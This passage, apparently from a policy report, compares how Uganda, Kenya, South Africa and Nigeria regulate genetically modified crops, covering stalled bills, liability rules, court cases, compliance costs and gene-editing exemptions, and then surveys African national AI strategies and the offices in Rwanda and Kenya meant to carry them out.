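Museveni opened a national biotechnology centre at Kawanda in 2003. Three years later, scientists there planted Uganda's first confined field trial, of a banana modified to resist a leaf disease called black sigatoka. The country had approved 17 field experiments by 2018, and the state's National Agricultural Research Organisation (NARO) took part in all of them. By the end of 2024 the council had received about 25 applications of all kinds, and the committee had approved more than 20 for trials.

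These trials were legal because the 1990 Act that created the council requires it to clear all scientific research in Uganda. Officials considered writing biosafety regulations under the same Act but dropped the idea because the Act did not provide adequately for decisions on commercial planting or penalties for breaking the rules. The Cabinet's 2008 biotechnology policy therefore committed the government to a separate law. In the meantime, the council has relied on guidelines and permit conditions. It can refuse to give a careless researcher another permit but has little power to impose penalties.

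Uganda required a new law before any environmental release partly by choice, and Zawedde and colleagues called this a policy decision in 2018. They thought existing seed and environmental laws could guide a release, though less well than a dedicated law. They also urged developers to apply for a release so that regulators could test their procedures. Medicines did not need a new law. Ugandans have used vaccines and hormones made by genetic engineering for more than four decades, and the National Drug Authority regulates them under its general powers over drugs.

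In 2018 researchers expected nine of their modified crops to be ready for release between 2018 and 2021. The nine included drought-tolerant maize, a banana rich in vitamin A, and a cassava that resists brown streak disease, which costs Ugandan growers more than $40 million a year. NARO and its partners have since finished the final trials of the cassava and the banana, collecting the data needed for a release decision. Uganda, unlike Kenya, had still not approved any modified crop for commercial planting by October 2025.

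### Two bills and two refusals

The Cabinet approved the National Biotechnology and Biosafety Bill in October 2012, with American support through PBS. The bill reached Parliament in February 2013, and a committee recommended it that November, but the parliamentary term ended in 2016 without a vote. The next Parliament passed it on 4 October 2017, according to the Parliament of Uganda's official record, *Bill Progress*. Scientists celebrated the bill's passage, while campaign groups protested against it.

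Museveni returned the bill on 21 December 2017 with 12 objections. His main argument, quoted in the EastAfrican's *Museveni declines to sign GMO bill into law*, was about ownership. Ugandan communities had bred their own millet, sorghum and Ankole cattle over millennia, and he thought the law would reward a patent holder for adding one trait but not the people who had developed the rest. He also wanted modified seed kept apart from indigenous seed in case problems emerged. *Uganda's President challenges nation's new GMO bill* (Ongu, 2017) reports that he asked for authority over modified organisms to move from the science ministry to his own office.

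The original *National Biotechnology and Biosafety Bill, 2012* (Parliament of Uganda, 2012) had 44 clauses, none of which dealt with patents, and it mentioned benefit sharing only as a general aim. Museveni was right that the bill offered communities little, but he wanted a safety law to settle who owned Uganda's seeds and livestock.

Parliament accepted most of the president's requests and passed the revised text on 28 November 2018 as the Genetic Engineering Regulatory Bill. In August 2019 he again refused to sign it. The table compares what he asked for, what Parliament did, and what he still wanted.

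| Museveni's request in 2017 | Parliament's response in 2018 | His position in August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the communities that developed local varieties | Provisions on sharing benefits | Wanted new clauses on this |
| Keep modified and indigenous organisms apart | A gene bank, and a duty on growers to prevent mixing | Wanted stronger isolation measures |
| Label modified products | A compulsory label | Wanted further changes |
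| Limit the technology to crops and animals | Limited to plants and animals, with human cloning banned | Still questioned the law's scope |
| Ban poisonous bacteria as inputs | Safety measures instead of a ban | Raised it again |
| Punish scientists who mix modified and indigenous organisms | Strict liability for developers | Wanted the liability clause reviewed |

One of the changes could have ended the field trials. Genetic Literacy Project's *Uganda’s GMO biosafety bill ensuring ‘no dangers’ likely to pass* (2018) reported that the parliamentary committee wanted to restrict confined field trials to greenhouses. Researchers run field trials to see how a crop performs outdoors, which they cannot learn in a greenhouse.

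Museveni maintained that Parliament had not fully dealt with many of his earlier points, according to The Independent's *American interest in Uganda’s GMO law*. The Speaker of Parliament, Rebecca Kadaga, complained that he was now proposing additional clauses, Business Focus reported. Each had a point, since Parliament had turned down his request about bacteria but had already added provisions on labels and on sharing benefits. Museveni also wrote that Uganda needed a law under which its scientists could do research, so he was not rejecting the technology outright (CGTN Africa's *Uganda president rejects GMO bill for second time*).

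### The 30-day rule

Uganda's constitution gives the president 30 days to sign a bill or send it back. If he does neither, he is treated as having signed it. The Speaker must then have a copy laid before Parliament, and the bill becomes law.

Museveni met this deadline in 2017, when he returned the bill ten days after receiving it. He appears to have missed it by months the second time. Parliament recorded presenting the revised bill to him on 28 November 2018, which would put the deadline at the end of December. *Uganda's Biosafety Bill May Soon Be Enacted into a Law* (2019), published by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, implies that he received the bill later but notes that the deadline had passed by late March.

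The rule did not settle the matter because Speaker Kadaga had to invoke it and did not. In *Museveni's GMO law dilemma*, the journalist Ronald Musoke recounts asking officials in May 2019 what had happened to the bill. The minister for the presidency said it was on the president's table, an official at the science ministry said they were waiting for his signature, and the Speaker's office refused to comment. When the president's refusal came in August, Kadaga did not declare it too late. She sent his letter and the bill back to the committee, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Uganda's president rejects GMO safety bill for second time* (2019). The scientists who had campaigned for a law disliked the revised version, so they had little reason to insist on the deadline.

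Parliament could still have overruled Museveni, because the constitution lets it pass a bill the president has returned twice if two-thirds of all members vote for it. Zawedde and colleagues thought in 2025 that such a majority had been unlikely. Some members openly sided with the president (Parliament of Uganda, *MPs support President’s rejection of GMO Bill*). The bill stayed on the agenda without further debate and lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in May 2021.

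The government started again in 2022, on Museveni's instructions. The prime minister's office led an assessment of the options and widened the planned law to cover gene therapy, because Ugandan researchers were working on treatments for sickle cell disease and HIV. In December 2024 it sent the assessment and drafting principles to the Cabinet's secretariat. Officials could not draft the new Biosafety and Biosecurity Bill until the government adopted both documents. It had not done so when the review appeared in October 2025, and it is unclear whether it has since. A different bill that reached Parliament in August 2026 would set up a regulator for veterinary medicines and farm chemicals, according to Odyek and Karugaba (2026), in *Govt moves to set up food and agriculture regulatory authority*.

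### Who pays for a contaminated field

The liability clause divided scientists and campaigners more sharply than any other change. Clause 35 of the 2018 bill made the owner or developer of a modified organism strictly liable for harm, whether or not they were at fault. It covered damage to health, the environment and community livelihoods, as well as "inconvenience".

Suppose a farmer plants genetically modified maize developed by NARO, and the neighbour grows ordinary maize for a buyer who pays extra for it. NARO told the farmer to leave a certain distance between the fields. Pollen blows across the boundary, and the buyer tests the neighbour's harvest, finds modified genes and cancels the order, which costs the neighbour two million shillings. The table shows who would pay under the 2012 bill, the 2018 bill and two alternatives proposed at the time.

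| Rule | The farmer kept the distance | The farmer planted too close |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 bill | The council can order a clean-up, but the bill gives the neighbour no compensation for the lost sale | The same, and the farmer may also face a fine |
| Fault-based liability | The neighbour bears the loss, unless NARO's advice was careless | The farmer pays |
| 2018 bill, strict liability | NARO pays | NARO pays, though the farmer has also broken the duty to prevent mixing |
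| Proposed amendment to the 2018 bill | A court decides whether to apply strict or fault-based liability | The same |

The 2012 bill would have let the council charge whoever caused the damage for restoring the land, even if nobody had been careless. But the neighbour would have had to sue under Uganda's general law to recover the lost two million shillings. A farmer who broke the conditions of an approval would have faced a fine of up to 480,000 shillings or a year in prison, but the bill did not direct any of that money to the neighbour.

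Under strict liability, the neighbour normally still has to prove that the modified maize caused the loss, although Genetic Literacy Project's *Question of liability* (2019) described clause 35 as presuming guilt. A member of Parliament tried to write this requirement into the bill because he thought commentators had misunderstood strict liability. His *Proposed Amendment on a Bill for Enactment of the Biosafety Act 2017* (Oboya, 2018) would also have let courts choose between the two kinds of liability. He worried that people would sue farmers for faults that were not their own. Parliament seems to have rejected the amendment, since later descriptions of the bill mention only strict liability.

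Campaigners supported the clause because they did not trust the regulators. Agnes Kirabo, who ran the Food Rights Alliance in Kampala, told Musoke that Uganda's institutions were too weak to protect people without it. Fairness is also a good argument for the clause, because the neighbour did not choose the modified crop and gains nothing from it, while the developer knows most about how it spreads. Fred Kyakulaga, who chaired the parliamentary committee, said the clause would make researchers more careful.

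The main argument against strict liability was that the developer would usually be the state. Alliance for Science's *Ugandan scientists skeptical of revised GMO bill* (2018) quotes an official named Makara, who said the government was making itself liable, assuming any scientist still wanted to do research under such a law. New Vision's *GMOs*, an opinion article, calls for fault-based liability and points out that other methods of plant breeding do not carry strict liability. A multinational seed company might be able to insure itself or pay claims out of sales, but a public institute giving farmers a vitamin-rich banana would have no sales income.

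Strict liability for proven losses like the neighbour's would have been reasonable. But the clause also covered "inconvenience" and harm to an "indigenous knowledge system", and nobody could estimate what liability for those would cost. A shorter list of damages, with a public fund to pay claims against state institutes, could have addressed much of the scientists' objection and still compensated the neighbour.

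Some critics of modified crops doubted the clause would work. An article in The Elephant, written with support from a food campaign, predicted that developers would blame farmers for using the seed incorrectly, and that investors would demand immunity before coming to Uganda. It also warned that the required distance between crops could take up a smallholder's entire plot, so a farmer with a larger neighbour might have to stop growing indigenous varieties.

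### Whether the process had room for critics

Campaigners took their case to the president partly because they had little influence on the council. Schnurr and Gore (2015), in *Getting to ‘Yes’*, argue that Uganda's policy and draft law resulted from institutions set up early on and "tailored towards the eventual endorsement of these technologies". If they are right, critics could comment on how to introduce modified crops safely but had no real chance in the process to question whether Uganda should introduce them.

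The 2012 bill supports this argument. It made the science council the regulator but also listed promoting the use of biotechnology among the law's aims. The minister was to appoint all 11 members of the biosafety committee on the council's recommendation, with one seat for civil society and one for farmers. In practice, the council drew some of its inspectors from NARO, which ran most of the trials. The 2018 paper that declared Uganda ready for environmental release had one author each from NARO, the council and PBS. An AI office that had to both promote and regulate the technology would probably face the same suspicion.

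Zawedde and colleagues give a more favourable account in their 2025 review, based on interviews with 20 people with long experience of the system. Several of the researchers work for NARO or the council, and the council paid for part of the study. They say the institutions grew because the council had to judge real applications and meet Uganda's duties under the Cartagena Protocol. They attribute public opposition to misinformation, fear of corporate control over seed, and ethical concerns, and say that campaigning against the bill influenced the president's refusals. They recommend steady public engagement with its own budget, and training for all the agencies involved instead of just a few.

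The review agrees with Schnurr and Gore that technical experts largely drafted the 2012 bill and that early discussions focused on researchers and regulators. Schnurr and Gore explain well why the bill took the form it did, but they published before either of Museveni's refusals to sign, and the institutions that supposedly existed to endorse modified crops have never approved one for farmers. Critics had little say on the committee but still won many of their demands in the 2018 bill. Musoke found campaigners urging Museveni to sign that bill, but when he refused, the Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa thanked him in its *Open Letter of Appreciation to the President of the Republic of Uganda* (2019).

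The review is more convincing about the progress of the trials than about the opposition to them. Misinformation may explain some fears about eating modified food, but the disputes over who owns local varieties and who pays for contamination were about fairness. More training would have helped the committee better judge whether a banana was safe to test, but the committee had no authority to divide profits or losses between scientists, companies and farmers.

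## South Africa and Nigeria, where regulators reached decisions

Kenya and Uganda had people who could assess a genetically modified crop, but neither state could give developers a final answer. Bailey, Willoughby and Grzywacz (2014), in *On Trial*, called this a "convenient deadlock". In their account, governments satisfied supporters of the technology by continuing to allow field trials, and satisfied its opponents by never allowing a release. South Africa had moved beyond trials long before, and Nigeria did so in 2016.

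### South Africa's council

South Africa has approved 34 genetically modified plant events for general planting since 1997, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025). An event is one particular insertion of new genes into a plant, which breeders can cross into many varieties. The main modified crops are maize, soybeans and cotton. ISAAA's *USDA FAS Releases Report on Agri-biotech Status of South Africa* summarises an earlier USDA report that put the area planted with modified crops at 2.7 million hectares, the largest in Africa.

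South Africa's first approvals came before its biosafety law took effect. A committee of scientists had advised on genetic experiments since the late 1970s, so the country already had experienced reviewers when Parliament passed the law in 1997. The law came into force in December 1999, almost four years before the Cartagena Protocol did.

South Africa's *Genetically Modified Organisms Act 15 of 1997*, as amended, gives decisions on these organisms to an Executive Council of up to ten people. Eight are officials from different government departments, including agriculture, environment, health and trade, and another is the chair of a scientific advisory committee. The council must reach consensus, and since 2010 a failure to agree has counted as a refusal. One department can therefore block a crop, but the applicant still gets an answer. The agriculture minister can prohibit an activity only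 on the council's recommendation, and must publish the ban in the official Gazette. Kenya's Cabinet banned modified food in 2012 without taking either step.

An applicant must advertise the plan, invite comments and submit a risk assessment. A registrar checks that the application is complete. The council decides whether to require separate studies of environmental and social effects, while the advisory committee reviews the science and makes a recommendation. The council can then refuse, approve with conditions, or approve for a limited period under monitoring. It can reopen a decision if new evidence appears. Anyone who objects can appeal to the minister, who appoints a board of experts to hear the case. They can then go to court.

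### Eleven months to approve, ten years in dispute

*African Centre for Biodiversity NPC v Minister of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries* (2024), a judgment of South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, describes the history of MON87460, a drought-tolerant maize. Monsanto advertised its plans in three newspapers in March and April 2014 and applied in July. Nobody objected. The advisory committee recommended approval in December, and the council granted the permit in June 2015, eleven months after the application.

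The African Centre for Biodiversity, the campaign group where Haidee Swanby had worked, appealed two months later. The appeal board rejected its case by a majority in September 2016, and the minister confirmed the decision. The group lost in the High Court in 2023 but won in the Supreme Court of Appeal in October 2024. On 4 November 2025 the Constitutional Court refused to hear the government's appeal, according to Mail & Guardian's *Constitutional Court upholds landmark ruling on GMO decision-making* (2025). The application went back to the council more than ten years after the permit was issued.

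The government lost because no document showed that anyone had considered whether Monsanto had to submit an environmental assessment. The Act required the council to decide that question, though it was free to decide that no assessment was needed. A dissenting member of the appeal board had already pointed out that the record was missing.

The judges did not rule on whether the maize was safe, although they said officials should have applied the precautionary principle. The campaigners' experts had questioned its safety because a fragment of the new protein had survived a digestion test, which can be a sign of an allergen, and because Monsanto had not studied allergic reactions to the pollen. They also noted that the application contained no data on cooked maize, the form in which South Africans usually eat it.

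An opinion article, Mail & Guardian's *How judicial overreach blocks progress in South African agriculture* (2024), objected that the maize had passed safety reviews in several other countries. But the charge of overreach is hard to sustain, because the court enforced an explicit duty and left the decision with the council. From the winning side, African Centre for Biodiversity's *Commercial approval of GM drought-tolerant maize set aside* (2024) accused the council of merely rubber-stamping the application. The missing record gives that accusation some support, although the advisory committee spent five months on the science.

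The lawsuit lasted about as long as Kenya's ban but did much less damage to the wider system, because it concerned one event and the council's other approvals stood. Kenya's Cabinet had decided on all modified crops at once, so a single injunction could stop all of them.

### Refusals, conditions and monitoring

A careless regulator could also have approved 34 events, so the approvals alone are poor evidence of good regulation. Refusals are better evidence, and South Africa has issued several.

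| Application | Applicant | Outcome | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import of maize altered for making biofuel | Syngenta, a seed and pesticide company | Refused, 2007 | Food safety |
| Field trial of cassava with altered starch | Agricultural Research Council, a state body | Refused, March 2007, with greenhouse work suggested instead | Too little information to assess the risk |
| Trial release of a modified organism to kill mosquitoes | Biological Control Products | Refused, July 2007 | Containment, and the need for an environmental assessment |
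| General release of an insect-resistant potato | Agricultural Research Council | Refused, 2009, and lost on appeal | Safety, health, and social and economic effects |

Most of the reviewers in the mosquito case had recommended approval, according to the minutes of the Executive Council for Genetically Modified Organisms (2007). Their chairperson disagreed, and the council sided with the chairperson. It also asked why the applicant had chosen South Africa when other African countries suffered more from mosquitoes.

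Moguldom reported that the state's research body developed the GM potato with money from USAID, to resist a moth that cost growers about 40 million rand ($5 million) a year. The growers' association opposed the potato because it feared resistance from consumers and harm to exports (Kriel (2008), in *'No GM potatoes yet!' PSA protests*). The potato did not win approval, despite its public developer and American funding.

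These four cases date from 2007 to 2009, and campaigners wrote much of the public account of them, including *South Africa rejects world first GM maize for biofuels* (African Centre for Biosafety and Center for Food Safety, 2007). The cases are good evidence that the council could refuse applications at that time, but weaker evidence of how it has decided since. In December 2019 it approved three types of maize that tolerate the weedkiller 2,4-D, after years of opposition.

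The council also attaches conditions to its approvals. One import approval in the Biosafety Clearing-House still requires the importer to obtain a permit before moving the crop across the border. South Africa has a guideline for annual reports from permit holders. Its inspectors can enter registered sites without a warrant. The Act makes whoever uses a modified organism liable for damage it causes.

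Field monitoring has been weaker. Growers of insect-resistant maize are supposed to plant some ordinary maize nearby, so that insects without resistance to it survive and breed. By 2007 South African researchers had found stem borers that could live on the modified maize, and many farmers had not planted the ordinary strips. The condition was sensible, but nobody seems to have enforced it well in the early years.

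### Nigeria's agency and its three crops

President Goodluck Jonathan signed Nigeria's biosafety law in April 2015. It created the National Biosafety Management Agency, which inspects sites, enforces the rules and issues the permits developers need to release a crop. A separate national committee then registers each variety, as it does for ordinary seed.

| Crop | Main developer | Release permit | First varieties registered |
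|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-resistant cotton | Monsanto | May 2016 | July 2018 |
| Insect-resistant cowpea | Institute for Agricultural Research, Zaria, with foreign partners | January 2019 | December 2019 |
| Insect-resistant, drought-tolerant maize | The same institute, with the African Agricultural Technology Foundation | October 2021 | January 2024 |

Nigeria was the first country to approve a genetically modified version of cowpea, a cheap source of protein across West Africa. Bailey and colleagues had found in 2014 that no modified trait developed for African farmers was yet in use. The cowpea became the first, after a Nigerian public institute took it through trials in the country. Nigeria also approved a modified wheat for import in July 2022, a month before South Africa did.

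About 100 organisations objected to Monsanto's applications in early 2016, before the first permit was issued, and the Health of Mother Earth Foundation, a Nigerian campaign group, has contested approvals ever since. In May 2024 the House of Representatives called for an investigation of modified crops and asked the agency to stop approving new ones until the investigation was over, but the resolution did not cancel existing permits.

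Officials had underestimated this resistance. *Navigating biosafety regulatory frameworks for genetic engineering in Africa* (Rabuma, Moronta-Barrios and Craig, 2024) reports a mid-2023 survey of African biosafety authorities about gene editing and related methods. Nigeria's authority acknowledged controversy in its response but described no social media campaign to stop the work. Nigeria's record is also harder to judge than South Africa's because its best-known decisions are all approvals.

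### What separates the decisive countries from the stalled ones

The table compares the four countries on five points that might explain why some reached decisions. Its figures for American funding are the Program for Biosafety Systems' awards up to 2013. These are only a rough guide to foreign funding because they leave out grants from the UN and private foundations.

| | South Africa | Nigeria | Kenya | Uganda |
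|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local scientists or firms wanting a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier regulator to build on | Scientific committee from the late 1970s | Office in the environment ministry | National committee from 1998 | National committee from 1996 |
| Clear final authority | Council, subject to appeal | Agency | Authority in law, Cabinet in practice | None for general planting |
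| Political backing | Steady | Steady from the executive, contested in parliament | Ban in 2012, reversed in 2022 | President refused two bills |
| American programme money | None listed | $0.55 million | $1.1 million | $2.4 million |

Local demand does not distinguish the two groups. Uganda's scientists had developed more crops than its regulators could ever release, and Kenya's state researchers applied to release maize during the ban. Having an earlier regulator does not distinguish them either, since all four countries had one. ISAAA's *Biotechnology in South Africa* (2007), an American report, credited South Africa's success partly to scientific expertise, but Uganda had also trained many specialists.

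Foreign money does not help explain the decisions either. Uganda received more than four times as much from the American programme as Nigeria did and still has no biosafety law. The aid did not necessarily cause the delay, because donors may have spent more where the work was harder.

The two groups differ most clearly in final authority and political backing. In South Africa and Nigeria, one body could approve or refuse a crop, and presidents and ministers mostly let its decisions stand. In Kenya the Cabinet overrode the regulator, and in Uganda the president kept the regulator from getting the power to decide.

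Political backing did not require public agreement. South Africans were still arguing about GMOs in August 2026, almost thirty years after the first approvals. Mayet (2026), director of the African Centre for Biodiversity, wrote in *The GMO myth* that corporate-controlled industrial farming leaves the structural causes of hunger in place. Doyer (2026), in *The real GMO issue is whether farmers are allowed to compete*, answered that denying farmers the technology would make them less competitive without curing hunger. The council could decide applications during the dispute because the Act did not require it to settle the whole argument.

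Four countries are far too few to prove any of this. Authority and backing also go together in all four, so the comparison cannot show which matters more. Backing is easy to call "steady" once a regulator has succeeded, so the explanation is partly circular. South Africa may be a special case, because it had large commercial farms and an established seed industry, and it made its first decisions before the campaigns against modified crops reached their height. Egypt, Burkina Faso and Sudan had also approved crops by 2014, and including them might change the pattern.

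Bailey and colleagues, who made a similar diagnosis, advised donors to concentrate on a few "best bet" countries with a committed government, real demand from farmers and less public distrust. That would probably produce more approvals for the money, but it would do little for a country whose ministers were still undecided.

### What compliance costs

Developers pay for the tests, trials and paperwork that regulators require. Falck-Zepeda and colleagues collected estimates for several African crops, in 2005 dollars.

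| Crop | Stages covered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Insect-resistant cotton, Kenya | Greenhouse trials to commercial approval | $772,000 |
| Insect-resistant maize, Kenya | Contained work only | $966,000 |
| Disease-resistant banana, Uganda | Laboratory to confined field trials | $1.06 million |

An older estimate put the cost for modified potatoes in South Africa at $980,000, while American companies spent $7 million to $15 million on each new product. African developers could often reuse safety data from countries that had already approved the same event. But bananas were expensive because regulators worldwide had reviewed very few modified ones.

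About a million dollars is still a lot for a public institute. The estimate for Uganda's banana is roughly seven times the average grant the Global Environment Facility gave a country to draft its whole biosafety framework. However, about 30% of the estimate was for laboratories and containment buildings, which scientists could reuse for other crops.

Costs also fell as regulators and applicants gained experience. The Kenyan maize project's first application, to import cut leaves in 2000, cost about $71,000 and took 13 months. Its 2004 application for a field trial cost about $25,000 and took three months, even though a field trial carries more risk than importing cut leaves.

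Delay can cost much more than compliance. One study in the book estimated that Uganda would lose $179 million to $365 million in benefits for each year it postponed the banana. A study of four crops in the Philippines found that raising compliance costs by as much as 400% hardly changed the expected benefits, while a delay of one to three years reduced them sharply. These calculations assume that the crop works, is safe and appeals to farmers, so a regulator cannot use them to judge whether a particular crop meets those conditions.

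Even so, the figures give some reason to doubt that cheaper procedures would have solved Uganda's problem. Its developers had already paid for the trials, but no one had the power to give them a decision.

### Exemptions for gene-edited crops

Several African governments have recently made the question easier to answer for gene-edited crops. An editing tool cuts the plant's DNA, and the cell repairs the cut, sometimes using a short template that scientists supply, which leaves a small change. Another method inserts a longer stretch of DNA, such as a whole foreign gene.

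Rabuma and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria decide case by case whether to exempt small gene edits. The African Centre for Biodiversity's *Latest GM & Biosafety Resources* lists Ghana, Malawi, Ethiopia and Burkina Faso as having adopted similar guidelines. The developer asks the regulator to examine the edited plant, and if it contains no foreign DNA, it can usually follow the ordinary route for new varieties.

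South Africa, by contrast, treats gene-edited crops as genetically modified organisms. Its Act does not cover ordinary mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and then select useful plants. Bailey and colleagues noted that this method carries the greatest risk of unintended genetic changes, and argued that risk depends mainly on the new trait and on how well breeders screen the plants. That is a good argument against regulating all gene-edited crops more strictly than crops bred by mutagenesis, though it could equally justify stricter checks on the latter.

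Kenya applied its guidelines to a staple food in May 2026. The National Biosafety Authority confirmed that bananas edited by the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture were not GMOs, because they contained no foreign genetic material. The bananas are meant to help farmers whose plants suffer from bacterial wilt. According to CGIAR's *Kenya Clears Path for Field Trials of Gene-Edited Banana* (2026), the researchers can now test them like any other new variety. The institute belongs to the CGIAR research network, which therefore has an interest in calling the decision a landmark.

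The decision also appears to put the bananas outside the March 2025 injunction, which concerns modified crops. Because Kenya's regulator classified the edited banana differently from modified maize, it could give a clear answer on the banana while the courts still held up the maize. The decision did not resolve who has the final say over GMOs.

The African Centre for Biodiversity objects that "powerful corporate, donor, and government interests" are pushing African states to deregulate gene editing. The charge about donors has some basis, since the American programme helped write several of the guidelines. Passing the test also does not prove that a crop is safe, because a small deletion can alter a plant's nutrients or toxins without leaving any foreign DNA. Conventional breeding can also cause such changes, and most governments regulate it lightly.

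The exemption is reasonable for small, well-understood edits, as long as regulators examine each plant before exempting it. They should also publish the evidence for each decision so that farmers and campaigners can check it, which Kenyans could not do with their task force's report.

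## African AI strategies and the offices meant to carry them out

African AI policy is roughly where biosafety policy was in the mid-2000s. Many governments have written a national strategy for using and governing AI, but few have followed it with a law or a working office. Onunwa and Shehu (2025) scored 20 countries on a twelve-point scale in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, a law or a system for monitoring progress.

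African governments are still producing new AI policy documents. In November 2026, Zimbabwe's Cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles to guide its AI strategy for 2026 to 2030 (Whitehead, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*, 2026). Shortly before, officials and development partners in Gabon had reviewed a draft AI strategy for the same years (Whitehead, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, 2026).

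### What the strategies and speeches contain

Iluobe and Selvan studied what some of the more active governments have written. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also examined the African Union's AI strategy and the national strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries (twelve, by the count in their introduction). They read each text in full and coded it by hand, because the texts were too few and too varied for software that sorts documents by topic.

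Each strategy received four ratings: tone, development emphasis, safety and framework depth. Tone could be enthusiastic (AI as an opportunity), instrumental (a tool to manage) or cautious (a field to restrain). Development emphasis measured how far the document presented AI as a way to transform the economy and public services. The safety rating measured how prominent risks and governance were, and framework depth measured how specific the document was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. Governments fell into three groups based on their speeches and statements: "development champions", which mostly promise growth, "governance advocates", which stress ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers", which do both.

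They also divided AI risks into two kinds. Proximate risks come from systems already in use and include disinformation, surveillance, biased decisions and cybercrime. Structural risks grow as AI becomes more capable and include misaligned systems, weaker democratic oversight and the concentration of power in a few states or companies.

Every strategy received the top rating for development emphasis, as did every speech except Morocco's, which was rated medium. Attention to safety varied much more.

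| Attention to safety | In strategies | In speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | Kenya, South Africa, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Of the nine countries in both the strategy and speech columns, four paid less attention to safety in speeches, and only South Africa paid more. Ethiopia had the largest drop. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI".

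A government can rate highly without having considered catastrophic risk. When the texts discussed danger, they dealt overwhelmingly with disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Nigeria's strategy has a formal system for assessing and classifying risks, and Kenya's treats the power of large platforms as a governance problem. But Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology or the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems, including loss of control.

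Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge most of their study's limits. The collection of speeches is small, covers only occasions when AI was the main subject, and omits some texts because of their language. The countries are among the most engaged on the continent, so the rest probably pay even less attention to safety. Iluobe and Selvan do not report checking whether other readers would give the same ratings. Their conclusion that structural risks seem to get "no attention at all" goes further than their findings, since Kenya's strategy discusses platform power.

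The two categories also do not separate ordinary from catastrophic harm. A cyberattack that shut down a country's banks would count as proximate, so a strategy with a strong cybersecurity chapter might do more to prevent a catastrophe than one that discussed misaligned AI in general terms.

The largest limit of official documents as evidence is that they often promise more than a government can do. Iluobe and Selvan rated the framework depth of every strategy except Mauritania's as "substantive", meaning that the documents describe institutions and procedures in some detail. Onunwa and Shehu also looked for budgets and laws, and found few. Their scores are better evidence of governance capacity, but Iluobe and Selvan better explain what governments think AI policy is for.

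### Rwanda's office and its money

Rwanda's Cabinet approved *The National AI Policy* in April 2023. The policy, from the Ministry of ICT and Innovation, recommended setting up a Responsible AI Office within the ministry during the first year. The office would coordinate the plan, monitor its progress and represent Rwanda abroad. Its duties did not include inspecting or prohibiting AI systems, so even a fully staffed office would not have been a regulator.

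The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, reported soon after Rwanda's AI policy was approved that it would cost $76.5 million over five years. At least $1.2 million of this, less than 2%, was already funded or budgeted. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026), both former civil servants from Bangladesh, cited the two figures as evidence of a gap between plans and practice. However, the $1.2 million includes only the money Rwanda had at the start.

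More money has come since, mainly for using AI. In 2025 Rwanda signed a $7.5 million agreement with the Gates Foundation to launch an AI Scaling Hub, according to The New Times' *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub* (2025). By June 2026 the hub had secured about $17 million, as Njoya reported in *Rwanda Launches Dedicated AI Agency to Drive Investment and Innovation* (2026). If all of that counts towards the policy, it covers 22% of the estimated cost. The hub supports projects in health, education and farming, so its funding is weak evidence of Rwanda's ability to oversee them.

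Sources disagree about whether Rwanda's Responsible AI Office has opened. In 2024 a ministry official told The New Times that the ministry had set up an AI office. Chowdhury and Das wrote in April 2026 that the Responsible AI Office had not yet opened. Three months later, the *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026) from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, described the office as established but found no public evidence of how far Rwanda's arrangements worked in practice. A small unit inside the ministry that lacked the role described in the policy would fit all three accounts.

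Rwanda's government has since chosen a different body, a National AI Agency, which the Cabinet approved on 8 June 2026. The ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, said in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency* that several institutions worked on AI but none had a single mandate to lead the work nationally. President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials on 27 October, for operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agency's mandate covers ethics and safety, along with research, skills, industry and commercialisation.

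It is unclear whether the agency has any enforcement powers. Moses Mugisha, who leads a Rwandan law students' association, argued in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026) that its mandate seems to favour promotion over enforcement. He gave the example of imported cars with self-driving hardware, which dealers already sell in Rwanda although nobody has certified the self-driving features for use there. If an owner switched those features on and the car hit someone, Rwandan law would not clearly settle who was liable. Critics distrusted Uganda's science council for combining the same two roles.

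Mugisha defends Rwanda's decision to train people before writing rules. Experience with biosafety offers some support for this, since many countries drafted biosafety laws without the staff to carry them out. But training does not give officials legal powers, and it can be brief. According to Cenfri's *Members of Rwandan Parliament receive training on AI*, about 150 Rwandan parliamentarians and staff attended a one-day course in November 2025. The course was about as long as the UN biosafety workshops for customs officers.

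### Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa

Kenya has more plans and more money than Rwanda. It launched its 2025–2030 strategy in March 2025, and Onunwa and Shehu put the budget at $1.1 billion. Williams (2026) reports in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* that much of the plan concerns infrastructure, such as more than 100,000 kilometres of optical fibre by 2027.

Several bodies share responsibility for AI in Kenya. The ICT ministry chairs a steering committee, a standing committee of the Cabinet directs the strategy, and the communications regulator lets companies test AI products under its supervision. A draft policy published for comment in July 2026 would add a national council. The Senate received an AI bill in 2026, before the policy was ready, and CIPIT reported debate about which should come first. Unless the final law settles who decides, Kenya could repeat the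 conflict between its Cabinet and its biosafety regulator.

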